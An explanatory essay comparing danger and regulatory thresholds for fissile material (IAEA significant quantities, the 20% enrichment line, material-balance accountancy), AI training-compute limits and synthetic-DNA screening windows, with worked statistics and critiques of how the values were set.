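# Danger thresholds for fissile material, training compute and synthetic DNA

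## What a danger threshold is and what it is used for

Controls on dangerous technologies often rest on a numerical threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, plans its inspections around a quantity of 8 kg of plutonium. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. US federal guidance recommends that companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences in stretches as short as 50 nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA.

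All of these numbers describe an input. Regulating inputs is attractive because inspectors can weigh plutonium, count computing operations and read a DNA sequence before anyone is harmed. Two terms help describe how closely such a number tracks the harm. A danger threshold is the amount or kind of an input at which serious harm becomes possible, whether or not anyone knows what it is. A regulatory threshold is the value or list that a rule names as the point at which duties or inspections begin. The danger threshold depends on physics, biology and the skill of whoever holds the input. Officials choose the regulatory threshold, and they consider cost, politics and ease of measurement as well as danger.

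### The three inputs

Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons both draw their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei by neutrons. In fissile material, even slow neutrons can split the nuclei. Each split releases more neutrons, which can sustain a chain reaction under the right conditions. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction under stated conditions. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The numbers identify isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a weapon-maker has to raise that share by enrichment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), calls this step the main barrier to weapon-usable uranium, because the isotopes have very similar properties. Ordinary power reactors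 use uranium with 3.5 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or more, and weapons-grade uranium is typically at 90% or more. Reactors make plutonium from uranium, and reprocessing plants then separate it chemically from the highly radioactive spent fuel.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by running large amounts of data through the model. This process is called training, and training compute is the total number of operations it takes, not the speed at which they are done. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that a single Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take some 53,000 such chips a week, and more chips in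 practice, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed. Regulators care about training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because it requires physical chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare training with uranium enrichment because both are long, expensive processes that outsiders can in principle monitor. They also concede that the comparison fails in some respects, since a capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium, and once someone publishes a model's parameters, other people can use it without paying for the training compute.

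Researchers order synthetic DNA by sending a sequence as text to a provider, which builds the molecule and ships it. The trade serves medicine and basic research, but *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the worry about it to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically. Many providers now compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a sequence of concern, which is roughly one that may contribute to disease or toxicity, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use, as Gammack describes from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. They then fill, delay or reject the order.

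The 50 nucleotides are the screening window for synthetic DNA, the shortest stretch that the provider has to check. More plutonium is more dangerous than less, and the same is loosely true of compute, but harmless DNA stays harmless at any length. The danger threshold for DNA therefore depends on the kind of DNA rather than the amount. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page of the US health department's preparedness office, the 2010 guidance had set the window at 200 base pairs.

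### A step and a slow rise

A graph can show the measured input on the horizontal axis and the chance that a case is dangerous on the vertical axis. An invented example has 1,000 cases, 100 at each of ten levels of the input.

The graph might be a step, with every case at levels 1 to 5 harmless and every case from level 6 upwards dangerous. A rule that begins at level 6 then makes no mistakes. A cautious regulator who begins at level 5 gains a margin of safety but also catches 100 harmless cases.

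Or the graph might rise slowly. None of the cases at level 1 is dangerous, 10 of the 100 at level 2 are, 20 at level 3, and so on up to 90 at level 10. In all there are 450 dangerous cases and 550 harmless ones, and the results depend on the cut-off like this:

| Cut-off | Dangerous cases below it | Harmless cases at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 10 | 360 |
| Level 6 | 100 | 150 |
| Level 9 | 280 | 30 |

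No cut-off in the table catches every dangerous case without also catching harmless ones. A cut-off at level 2 would catch every dangerous case, but also 450 of the 550 harmless ones. Heim and Koessler describe the same trade-off for training compute, where a threshold may cover too much if it is low and too little if it is high.

Where the threshold should go also depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous case compared with burdening a harmless one, so two regulators who accept the same curve can still choose different thresholds. If a miss is *w* times as bad, the threshold should catch every case whose chance of being dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + *w*). If the two errors are equally bad, that chance is one half, which the curve reaches around level 6. If a miss is nine times as bad, the chance is one tenth, which the curve reaches around level 2.

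An abrupt step in danger causes much the same trouble as a slow rise if nobody knows where the step is. Suppose danger begins abruptly, and is equally likely to begin at each level from 2 to 10 or nowhere on the scale. Then a case at level 2 has a 10% chance of being dangerous, one at level 3 has a 20% chance, and one at level 10 has a 90% chance, the same as on the slow rise. But research may find a hidden step, and the regulator can then move the line there. On a true slow rise, better knowledge of the curve only helps the regulator predict how many mistakes to expect, and reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires measuring something else as well.

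A danger threshold is sharp if the chance of harm rises steeply over a narrow range of the measured input. It is fuzzy if the chance rises gradually, or if nobody knows where it rises.

A chain reaction in fissile material dies out below the critical mass and sustains itself at that mass. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the amount needed for a weapon varies with the enrichment, the sophistication of the design and the intended yield. The sharp threshold therefore falls at a different amount for each builder, and an inspector does not know who the builder is. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, and attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary.

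Risk seems to rise fairly gradually with training compute, and the connection between them is indirect. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on the training task or on held-out data), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Heim and Koessler consider all of these correlations imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Some abilities also appear to arrive in jumps, though this may be partly due to how researchers score them.

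### Forbidding, looking closer and setting sensitivity

How much a fuzzy danger threshold matters depends on what follows from crossing the regulatory one.

The strictest use of a threshold is to ban everything above it. Sastry and colleagues discuss "compute caps", physical restrictions on connections between chips that would limit the compute anyone can assemble. They offer the idea as an illustration and disagree among themselves about which of their mechanisms would be desirable. Such a ban suits a danger that jumps sharply at the threshold. If danger rises gradually, the ban blocks every harmless case above the line and allows the dangerous cases below it. Nuclear safeguards do not use their kilogram thresholds this way. For states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for explosives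 or for purposes unknown. The definition sets no minimum amount, so a state that takes 1 kg for a bomb breaks its undertaking, just as one that takes 8 kg does.

A threshold can instead trigger a closer look. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model, but may argue that the model does not pose the risk that the law presumes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise uses compute as an initial filter and relies mainly on capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do in tests, to trigger further safety measures. Heim and Koessler sensibly suggest that cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. Older regimes work similarly. For example, states that have accepted the IAEA's additional protocol must report exports of heavy water for reactors once shipments to one country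 exceed 200 kg of deuterium in twelve months.

The invented figures show why the closer look helps. A cut-off at level 3 catches 440 dangerous cases and 360 harmless ones. If a follow-up test then rightly clears 90% of the harmless cases and wrongly clears 5% of the dangerous ones, the regulator stops 36 harmless cases and misses 32 dangerous ones, 10 below the cut-off and 22 in the test. A single cut-off at level 6 would have stopped 150 harmless cases and missed 100 dangerous ones. The benefit depends on the quality of the second test and on whether the regulator has the resources to run it 800 times.

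The third use is to set the sensitivity of inspections. The 8 kg figure is the IAEA's significant quantity (SQ) for plutonium, the approximate amount for which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. At a given plant, IAEA inspectors aim to check enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over an accounting period. A theft of 5 kg is still a violation, but the agency has not designed its inspections to catch one that small. Lowering the SQ would cost money. Moore estimates that halving it for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, which makes the figure politically charged among member states.

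Gene synthesis rules combine all of these uses. The 50-nucleotide window sets the sensitivity of the search, and a match triggers a closer look. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that the US policy of November 2026 adds a prohibition for benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy applies only to buyers who take federal life-science money.

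### Five tests

Five questions help to judge a regulatory threshold, whatever the input.

Danger may change only slightly at a legal threshold. Uranium is legally classed as highly enriched (HEU) at 20% enrichment, but the material itself changes only a little at that point. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites independent analysis which strongly suggests that uranium enriched to somewhat below 20% is also usable in a weapon, in larger quantities.

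The three inputs differ in how easily they can be measured. Plutonium in a sealed container is easy to account for, but material that clings to pipes and filters inside a plant, known as hold-up, is not. The IAEA says that operators mainly estimate hold-up from models, which have larger uncertainties than ordinary measurements. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, although Heim and Koessler found no standardised method in 2024. The danger of a DNA sequence is hard to measure even though the sequence itself can be read exactly. Gammack warns that AI tools can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a harmful function while looking less like anything in the databases.

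It also matters whether separate amounts add up. Eight thefts of 1 kg of plutonium make 8 kg, and the IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for a series of small removals that adds up to one SQ. Compute adds up within the training of one model, but training two models separately on half the amount each produces two smaller models, which may or may not be as worrying as one large one. DNA fragments can also combine, but a reviewer cannot simply sum them because, as Gammack notes, the components of a concerning design may appear harmless when reviewed separately.

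A threshold that was well placed when officials set it may not stay that way. Heim and Koessler say a compute threshold might need to be lowered as better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. They also say it might be raised if evidence shows that the models it covers pose little risk. The nuclear properties of plutonium do not change, but the skill of the people who might misuse it can change.

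Finally, it matters whether the parties agree on the threshold. They may agree on a number but not on the danger, or the reverse, and if they disagree about an input that crosses borders, buyers can look for it in another country. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34% and notes that customers could avoid an American rule by ordering elsewhere. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives under way. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that US screening requirements may spread abroad because companies want to sell in the American market, rather than through multilateral diplomacy.

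## How the 8 kg and 25 kg values were set

A neutron released by fission may split another nucleus, be absorbed by a nucleus that does not split, or escape through the surface of the material. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, each generation of fissions is smaller than the last and the chain reaction dies out, whereas if *k* is above 1, the generations get larger and the reaction grows. A small change in *k* near 1 can therefore determine whether the reaction grows or dies out.

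If 1,000 nuclei split at the start, about 7 split in the 500th generation after that when *k* is 0.99, and about 145,000 when *k* is 1.01. A 2% difference in *k* therefore changes the result by a factor of more than 20,000. Physics, rather than any official, determines where this discontinuity lies.

A larger lump of material has less surface in proportion to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and *k* rises. The critical mass is the amount at which *k* reaches 1. For uranium, it falls as the share of uranium-235 rises, and it falls further if something around the material reflects escaping neutrons back in. It also depends on the material's shape, density and chemical form.

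A critical mass alone does not make a bomb, since every reactor running at steady power has one and holds *k* at about 1. The amount of material a weapon requires also depends on who builds it, so the IAEA needed a figure it could apply without knowing who the builder was.

### What a significant quantity counts

In the 2022 edition of its glossary, the IAEA words the definition of an SQ cautiously, as roughly the amount at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It adds that SQs allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing, and that readers should not confuse them with critical masses. These are the current values:

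| Material | One SQ |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of contained uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Because an SQ includes an allowance for losses, it describes the amount that goes missing from a plant, not the amount that ends up in a device. Some material always stays behind in scrap and residues when a manufacturer turns it into metal parts, so a state has to take more than it will finally use. The size of the allowance is hard to find out. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) notes that the experts who recommended 25 kg allowed for processing losses, but reports finding no further discussion of what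 sort of device they had in mind. Some of the detail was probably withheld deliberately, since a full published derivation would also help a bomb-maker.

The IAEA calls plutonium, uranium-233 and HEU "direct use" material, because a weapon-maker could use them without enriching them further or transmuting them in a reactor. Everything else is "indirect use" material, which needs more processing first and has larger SQs.

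The 8 kg value applies to plutonium of almost any isotopic composition. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes weapons-grade plutonium as containing no more than 7% plutonium-240, while plutonium from power reactors contains 19% or more. Power-reactor plutonium is less attractive for weapons, but 8 kg of either kind counts as one SQ. DFAT explains this as a policy choice. Fast neutrons can split all the plutonium isotopes, so in theory someone could make an explosive from any grade, though its yield might be unpredictable. The only exception is plutonium containing 80% or more plutonium-238, which the IAEA exempts from safeguards.

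The 25 kg value refers only to the uranium-235 in the material, which people often get wrong. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues criticise a White House blog post which stated that the 400 kg of HEU removed from more than ten countries was enough for 16 bombs. The number 16 appears to come from dividing 400 by 25. But some of the material was Soviet-supplied fuel at 30 or 40% enrichment. If the average was 36%, the 400 kg contained 144 kg of uranium-235, which is fewer than six SQs.

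### Where the values came from

The IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which dates from the early 1970s, sets the objective of detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" in good time, but it does not define how much is significant. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the job of finding a number went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts who advise the agency. SAGSI spent several years on it and decided that four things needed numbers: the quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection, and the probability of a false alarm.

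SAGSI sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and Cochran reports that the agency accepted them on those terms. The estimates appeared in the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, in 1980. The 2022 edition has the same uranium values, 25 kg and 75 kg.

The values for direct-use material seem to go back further still. The IAEA has also called 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 "threshold amounts", meaning roughly what a single nuclear device requires, and cited a 1967 United Nations document as the source. It has described the SQs as relating to a state's first nuclear explosive. This assumption is narrower than the wording of the definition suggests, because a first attempt is likely to use more material than an experienced laboratory would.

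Diplomacy also played a part. A declassified paper by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) records that the State Department sent a cable on safeguards on 23 October, two days before talks in Europe, without the commission's clearance. The cable proposed several numerical criteria for plutonium and for uranium of high and low fissile content. According to the NRC, the executive branch wanted to put a US position on record quickly, hoping to influence discussions with the IAEA and with Euratom, the European nuclear agency. The NRC paper appears to be the nearly 50-year-old document that Lyman (2025), in *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk*, calls an important piece of the puzzle of the safeguards system's "murky origins". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), which published Lyman's article, describes that document as NRC comments on a State Department cable, which matches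 the paper. If they are the same document, at least one government was pressing for particular numbers at about the time the technical experts were working out theirs.

### Whether the values are too high

The best-known critic of the values is the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Cochran, who worked there, repeats the conclusion of an earlier NRDC report that the SQs for direct-use material are "not technically valid or defensible". The group proposed cutting the values for plutonium and HEU to about one-eighth. It based its case on estimates of how much material a weapon requires at different levels of technical skill. Even for a builder with little skill, these estimates are well below the IAEA's figures.

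The US Department of Energy's figure of 4 kg for plutonium gives the critics some support. It shows that a government with long experience of making nuclear weapons thinks it worth planning for half the IAEA's 8 kg. Moore does not spell out the assumptions about the adversary behind the figure, so 4 kg may not be right for the IAEA's purpose.

The IAEA's assumptions about time and quantity are also mismatched. When the agency estimates how quickly a state could turn diverted material into weapon components, it assumes that the state already has all the facilities it needs, has tested its processes, and has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts. It assumes a well-prepared programme when estimating time, but it sets the quantity for a beginner. Cochran makes the related point that substantially lower SQs could also change the time estimates.

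Another criticism is that the values are inconsistent across materials. Moore cites an article by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko in the *Nonproliferation Review* (2016), which compared the SQs of different materials with the categories that national regulators use. It concluded that the present values may leave some materials under-regulated and subject others to disproportionately tight accounting. On that view, dividing every value by the same number would preserve the inconsistencies, and it would be better to reconsider each material separately.

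Moore's own article, from December 2025, is mainly about what the SQ means. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had described it as commonly understood to be the approximate amount needed for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb. Other writers call it the minimum amount for a weapon. Moore considers both descriptions wrong because the IAEA defines the SQ as an amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a weapon. Moore's correction fits the glossary, but Lyman's description is understandable given the IAEA's older references to "threshold amounts" for a single device.

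But the values are harder to defend on the stricter reading, in which the SQ is the amount at which a weapon can't be ruled out, because evidence that a capable state can manage with less than 8 kg then counts directly against that value. If the SQ were the typical amount in a first bomb, 8 kg could be about right even though some builders can manage with less. Moore concludes that there is an arguable "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough for a weapon without detection. He says the agency should acknowledge the hole, keep evaluating it and adjust the values if the risk becomes too great, but he does not call for a particular new value.

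Defenders of the present values reasonably point out that diverting less than one SQ is still a violation, and that the chance of detecting it does not fall to zero just below 8 kg. An inspection with a good chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg has some chance of detecting the loss of 5 kg, and a government planning a diversion has to take that into account.

Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues defend the SQ as a reference point because governments have accepted it as the basis for safeguards and because it does not depend on the expertise of a particular state or group. They do so even though they find the NRDC's case for lower values convincing, at least in some contexts, and accept that states can build weapons with much smaller amounts. Without the SQ, anyone discussing a stockpile would have to estimate what its owner could build, and much of the evidence for such estimates is secret. They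 add that a White House official would find it far easier to get clearance for the IAEA's figure than for one from a weapons laboratory.

This is a good argument for having one agreed number, but it would apply equally well to 4 kg once states had agreed on that. The reasons to keep 8 kg in particular are that it is already in place and that a lower figure would mean more inspections and a larger budget. The critics seem to have the better technical case, since even sympathetic analysts concede that capable states need less. It is not clear from open sources how much lower the values should be, and that would also depend on which builder the IAEA wants to guard against.

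### The step at 20%

The rule departs most clearly from the physics at the boundary between low and highly enriched uranium. At 20% enrichment, one SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is 125 kg of uranium (25/0.20). At 19.9%, the 75 kg value applies instead, and one SQ is about 377 kg of uranium (75/0.199). If the 25 kg value still applied at 19.9%, one SQ would be 125.6 kg of uranium. The switch to the 75 kg value therefore accounts for 251 kg of the increase, and the lower enrichment for 0.6 kg.

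For example, blending about 0.65 kg of natural uranium into 125 kg of uranium enriched to 20% lowers the enrichment to 19.9%. All the original uranium-235 is still there, but it now counts as a third of an SQ instead of a full one.

The IAEA has another unit that does not jump at this point. The effective kilogram, which helps to determine whether a site counts as a full nuclear facility, is the weight of the uranium in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment, for any enrichment of 1% or more. Here are the two measures applied to 100 kg of uranium on either side of the line:

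| | At 19.9% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Contained uranium-235 | 19.9 kg | 20.0 kg |
| Effective kilograms | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Significant quantities | 0.27 | 0.80 |

Even so, the line between low and high enrichment is not arbitrary. A report by the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory attributes it to technical studies, and US regulators and the IAEA then wrote it into their rules. Low-enriched uranium is much less useful for making weapons than highly enriched uranium, and a rule that treats the two differently needs a boundary somewhere.

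But the effort needed to enrich uranium rises smoothly around 20%. DFAT gives figures for separation work, the standard measure of that effort, starting from a fixed stock of natural uranium. Reaching 3.6%, typical of power reactor fuel, takes about 64% of the work needed to reach 93%. Reaching 19.9%, just below the legal line, takes about 90% of it.

A single 75 kg value for all uranium below 20% enrichment is simple to apply, but it is more lenient at the top of that range than at the bottom because it allows too little for the enrichment already done. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at 20%, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, could be further enriched to make about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium. That is roughly three SQs of HEU from material that would count as one SQ if it were just below 20%. Enriching natural uranium leaves a larger share of its uranium-235 in the waste,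 and on DFAT's figures the 10 tonnes that make one SQ would yield fewer than two SQs of HEU.

For decades this mattered little, because power reactors used fuel enriched to less than 5% and little uranium was in the upper part of the range. That may soon change, because many designs for small modular reactors would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which has between 10 and 20% uranium-235. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), including Richard Garwin, who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, argued in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons lies below the internationally recognised line at 20%, and that large government spending on HALEU therefore threatens the system of control.

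A second work by Lyman, *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), addresses protection against theft. Regulators sort nuclear material into categories by how strongly its owner must guard it, and Category I is the strictest. No amount of HALEU falls into Category I, even though the new reactor projects would use between hundreds of kilograms and tens of tonnes. Lyman proposes that owners protect any amount containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235 similarly to Category I material. At 19.9% enrichment, that is about 100 kg of uranium, or roughly a quarter of one IAEA SQ.

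Lyman concedes that HALEU would probably make a less efficient weapon than HEU in a similar design. He also cites US national laboratory reports that judge its direct use in weapons to be impractical but not impossible. His opponents can accept this description and still disagree with him about the rule. The impracticality is a good reason to treat HALEU as less dangerous than HEU, but the remaining possibility is a good reason not to keep it out of the top category regardless of quantity, especially in a system whose basic unit is the amount at which a weapon "cannot be excluded".

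The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, objected to the *Science* article in an open letter but accepted that the proliferation risks need continual evaluation. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American weapons stockpile, took a middle position. Its head, Jill Hruby, wrote that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* quotes her call for "risk-informed and adaptive approaches". IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from an international panel of arms-control experts, reported that her agency was finalising plans to ask the US National Academies for a study of HALEU. Hruby's list describes the problem fairly, but enrichment is the only one of its four factors that determines which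 side of the 20% line a batch falls on.

DFAT considered whether the IAEA should start HEU at a different enrichment or add an intermediate category between low and high. Moving the boundary would still leave one large step, while an intermediate category would replace it with two smaller ones that follow the physics more closely. But DFAT's version of the intermediate category would also have raised the enrichment at which HEU begins, which might have relaxed the treatment of some uranium above 20%. Lyman, by contrast, wants stricter treatment of uranium below 20%.

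A smooth formula raises the same disagreement. If the IAEA defined one SQ of uranium as 25 effective kilograms, the jump at 20% would disappear. But one SQ at 20% would then be 625 kg of uranium instead of 125 kg, because squaring the enrichment heavily discounts less enriched material. The formula would also not account for the state's ability to enrich the uranium further.

DFAT preferred to keep the formal categories mostly unchanged, because many of them are part of the IAEA's statute and of treaties, and because it worried that a new scheme would make inspections too rigid. It suggested that IAEA staff could informally consider the differences between materials when deciding how often to inspect, with written guidelines so that states could see how staff used their judgement.

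## How the IAEA turns kilograms into inspections

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must declare its civilian nuclear material to the IAEA, not including ore in a mine. The full procedures begin when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. From then on, the state reports what it holds, what arrives and what leaves. It also describes the design of each facility, which the IAEA uses to divide the site into material balance areas. In each area, the operator can measure everything that goes in or out and take stock of what is inside.

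Under IAEA rules, operators record plutonium in grams, and enriched uranium in grams of total uranium and of contained uranium-235. The IAEA uses the SQ to decide how thoroughly to check these records, though the SQ plays no part in the records themselves.

### The quantity goal and the timeliness goal

The agency's goal for inspecting a facility has two parts. The quantity goal is to detect the diversion of one SQ or more between two stocktakings, which are usually a year apart. The timeliness goal is to detect the sudden removal of one SQ soon enough for the warning to be useful. That deadline depends on the conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components.

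The table sets the conversion times in the 2022 glossary beside the timeliness goals that Cochran quotes from an earlier edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of plutonium or HEU | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20%, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

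Cochran thinks the IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days to turn metal into bomb parts is reasonable. He estimates that Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb within nine days of receiving the metal. But he finds it puzzling that the IAEA's goal for detecting a diversion of the same material is a month, since a state could finish the parts before the next inspection was due. He also objects that a month is too short for diplomacy, because IAEA staff have to report to the agency's board and the board to the UN Security Council before anyone puts pressure on the state. A shorter detection goal would address the first objection but require more frequent inspections. It wouldn't resolve the second, because even immediate detection would leave governments only a week or two to act.

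The IAEA applies these goals differently from state to state. Under the criteria it developed between 1988 and 1995, it assumed that any state might be able to convert diverted material, regardless of what else it knew about that state. Since the early 2000s it has been writing a separate plan for each state, based on an analysis of the routes by which that state could acquire weapon-usable material. It can inspect less intensively where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities in the country as a whole. The plans still use the SQ as their unit, so the 8 kg and 25 kg figures stay the same. The IAEA defines an acquisition path as a series of steps leading to one SQ of metal, and a typical target is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period.

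In a hypothetical store of 1,000 identical cans, each holding half a kilogram of plutonium, 16 cans make one SQ. If inspectors choose *n* cans at random, the chance that they miss all of a particular 16 is roughly (1 − *n*/1,000)^16. They have to check about 170 cans for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 16, but only about 42 for a 50% chance. The IAEA's glossary gives 50% as an example of the required probability for fresh reactor fuel items with "gross defects", meaning that most or all of the material is missing. The required probability can therefore affect the workload as much as the SQ does, although outsiders argue about it much less.

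### Closing the balance

Counting works for material in sealed cans or finished fuel assemblies. At plants that handle plutonium or uranium as liquid and powder, inspectors depend on measurement. The operator periodically takes stock of everything in the area, and the inspectors verify the result and compare it with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

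Receipts here include anything the plant produces, and shipments include known losses such as radioactive decay and measured waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 597 kg at the end. By the books it should have 600 kg, so the MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF means the plant found more material than it expected.

Where operators only count items, the MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. At a plant that handles material in bulk, the IAEA expects some MUF even if everyone is honest, because each of the four terms is a measurement with its own error. Statisticians combine these errors into a standard deviation, σ(MUF), which measures how widely the MUF would scatter around zero if nothing were missing. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing is missing, the MUF falls within one σ of zero about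 two-thirds of the time and within two σ about 95% of the time.

A MUF of 3 kg therefore can't be interpreted without knowing σ. If σ is 1 kg, a MUF of 3 kg is very hard to explain as measurement error. If σ is 80 kg, measurement error could easily produce a MUF of 3 kg or even 50 kg, and a MUF of zero would not rule out a loss of several SQs.

The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects for each type of plant. It set these values in the 1970s from operating experience, and they are still in the 2022 glossary. The last column below applies them to the SQ values, on the assumption that the two uranium plants handle only low-enriched material.

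| Type of plant | Expected σ, as a share of material handled | Amount handled at which σ equals one SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 800 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 1,600 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 25,000 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 37,500 kg of uranium-235 |

At 5% enrichment, 500 tonnes of uranium contains 25,000 kg of uranium-235. The uranium plants have an advantage because their measurements are better and the significant quantity (SQ) for low-enriched uranium is larger.

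### A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year

The hardest case is a large reprocessing plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* works through the figures for Rokkasho in Japan, which has a capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of that fuel is plutonium, or about 8,000 kg a year. An overall measurement uncertainty of 1% is therefore 80 kg, or ten SQs.

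The 1% agrees with the IAEA's own value for this type of plant and is at the upper end of Cochran's estimate of the typical discrepancy, 0.5 to 1% of the amount handled. On his figures, even a pilot plant that takes in 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year would have a discrepancy of 0.5 to 1 SQ.

If inspectors investigated whenever the MUF exceeded 8 kg, a plant with nothing missing and a σ of 80 kg would trigger an investigation in about 46% of years. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the IAEA would have to set the alarm at about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A real loss of 8 kg would then set off the alarm with a probability of about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 263 kg, or 33 SQs.

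Detecting the loss of a single SQ with the same two error rates would require a σ of about 2.4 kg. That is 0.03% of 8,000 kg, less than a thirtieth of the expected 1%. With a 1% uncertainty, the yearly balance meets this standard only if the plant handles no more than about 240 kg of plutonium a year.

Closing the balance more often helps somewhat. In a month the plant handles about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg, slightly less than one SQ. In the IAEA's version of this, called near real time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed records continuously available and inspectors can draw up balances between the annual stocktakings. The 6.7 kg figure is optimistic because the operator has to estimate some of what is inside the equipment while the plant is running.

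More balances also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each monthly balance has a 5% chance of one and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the IAEA would have to raise the monthly alarm threshold to about 17.5 kg. A sudden loss of 24 kg, or three SQs, would then have about an 83% chance of triggering the alarm, compared with 9% for the annual balance. For a loss of 8 kg, or one SQ, the chance of detection would rise only from 6% to 8%. Monthly balances therefore help greatly against large, sudden losses but do not meet the one-SQ goal by themselves.

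Monthly measurements help less with the yearly total, because some errors repeat. If the twelve monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the yearly uncertainty is about 23 kg (6.7 × √12). But a scale that reads 1% high in January probably still reads 1% high in June. If the whole error repeats every month, nothing cancels and the yearly uncertainty is 80 kg again. Real plants have both kinds of error. If the repeating part is 0.6% and the independent part 0.8%, together 1% in any one month, the yearly uncertainty is about 51 kg, or more than six SQs. Better calibration reduces the repeating part, but taking more measurements with the same instrument does not.

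### Seals, cameras and short-notice visits

The IAEA knows that accountancy cannot reliably detect the loss of one SQ at a plant of this size, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials gives the 80 kg as the reason the agency requires additional measures. With most of these measures, inspectors check that material has stayed in place or moved only as declared, so they do not have to rely on remeasuring it all.

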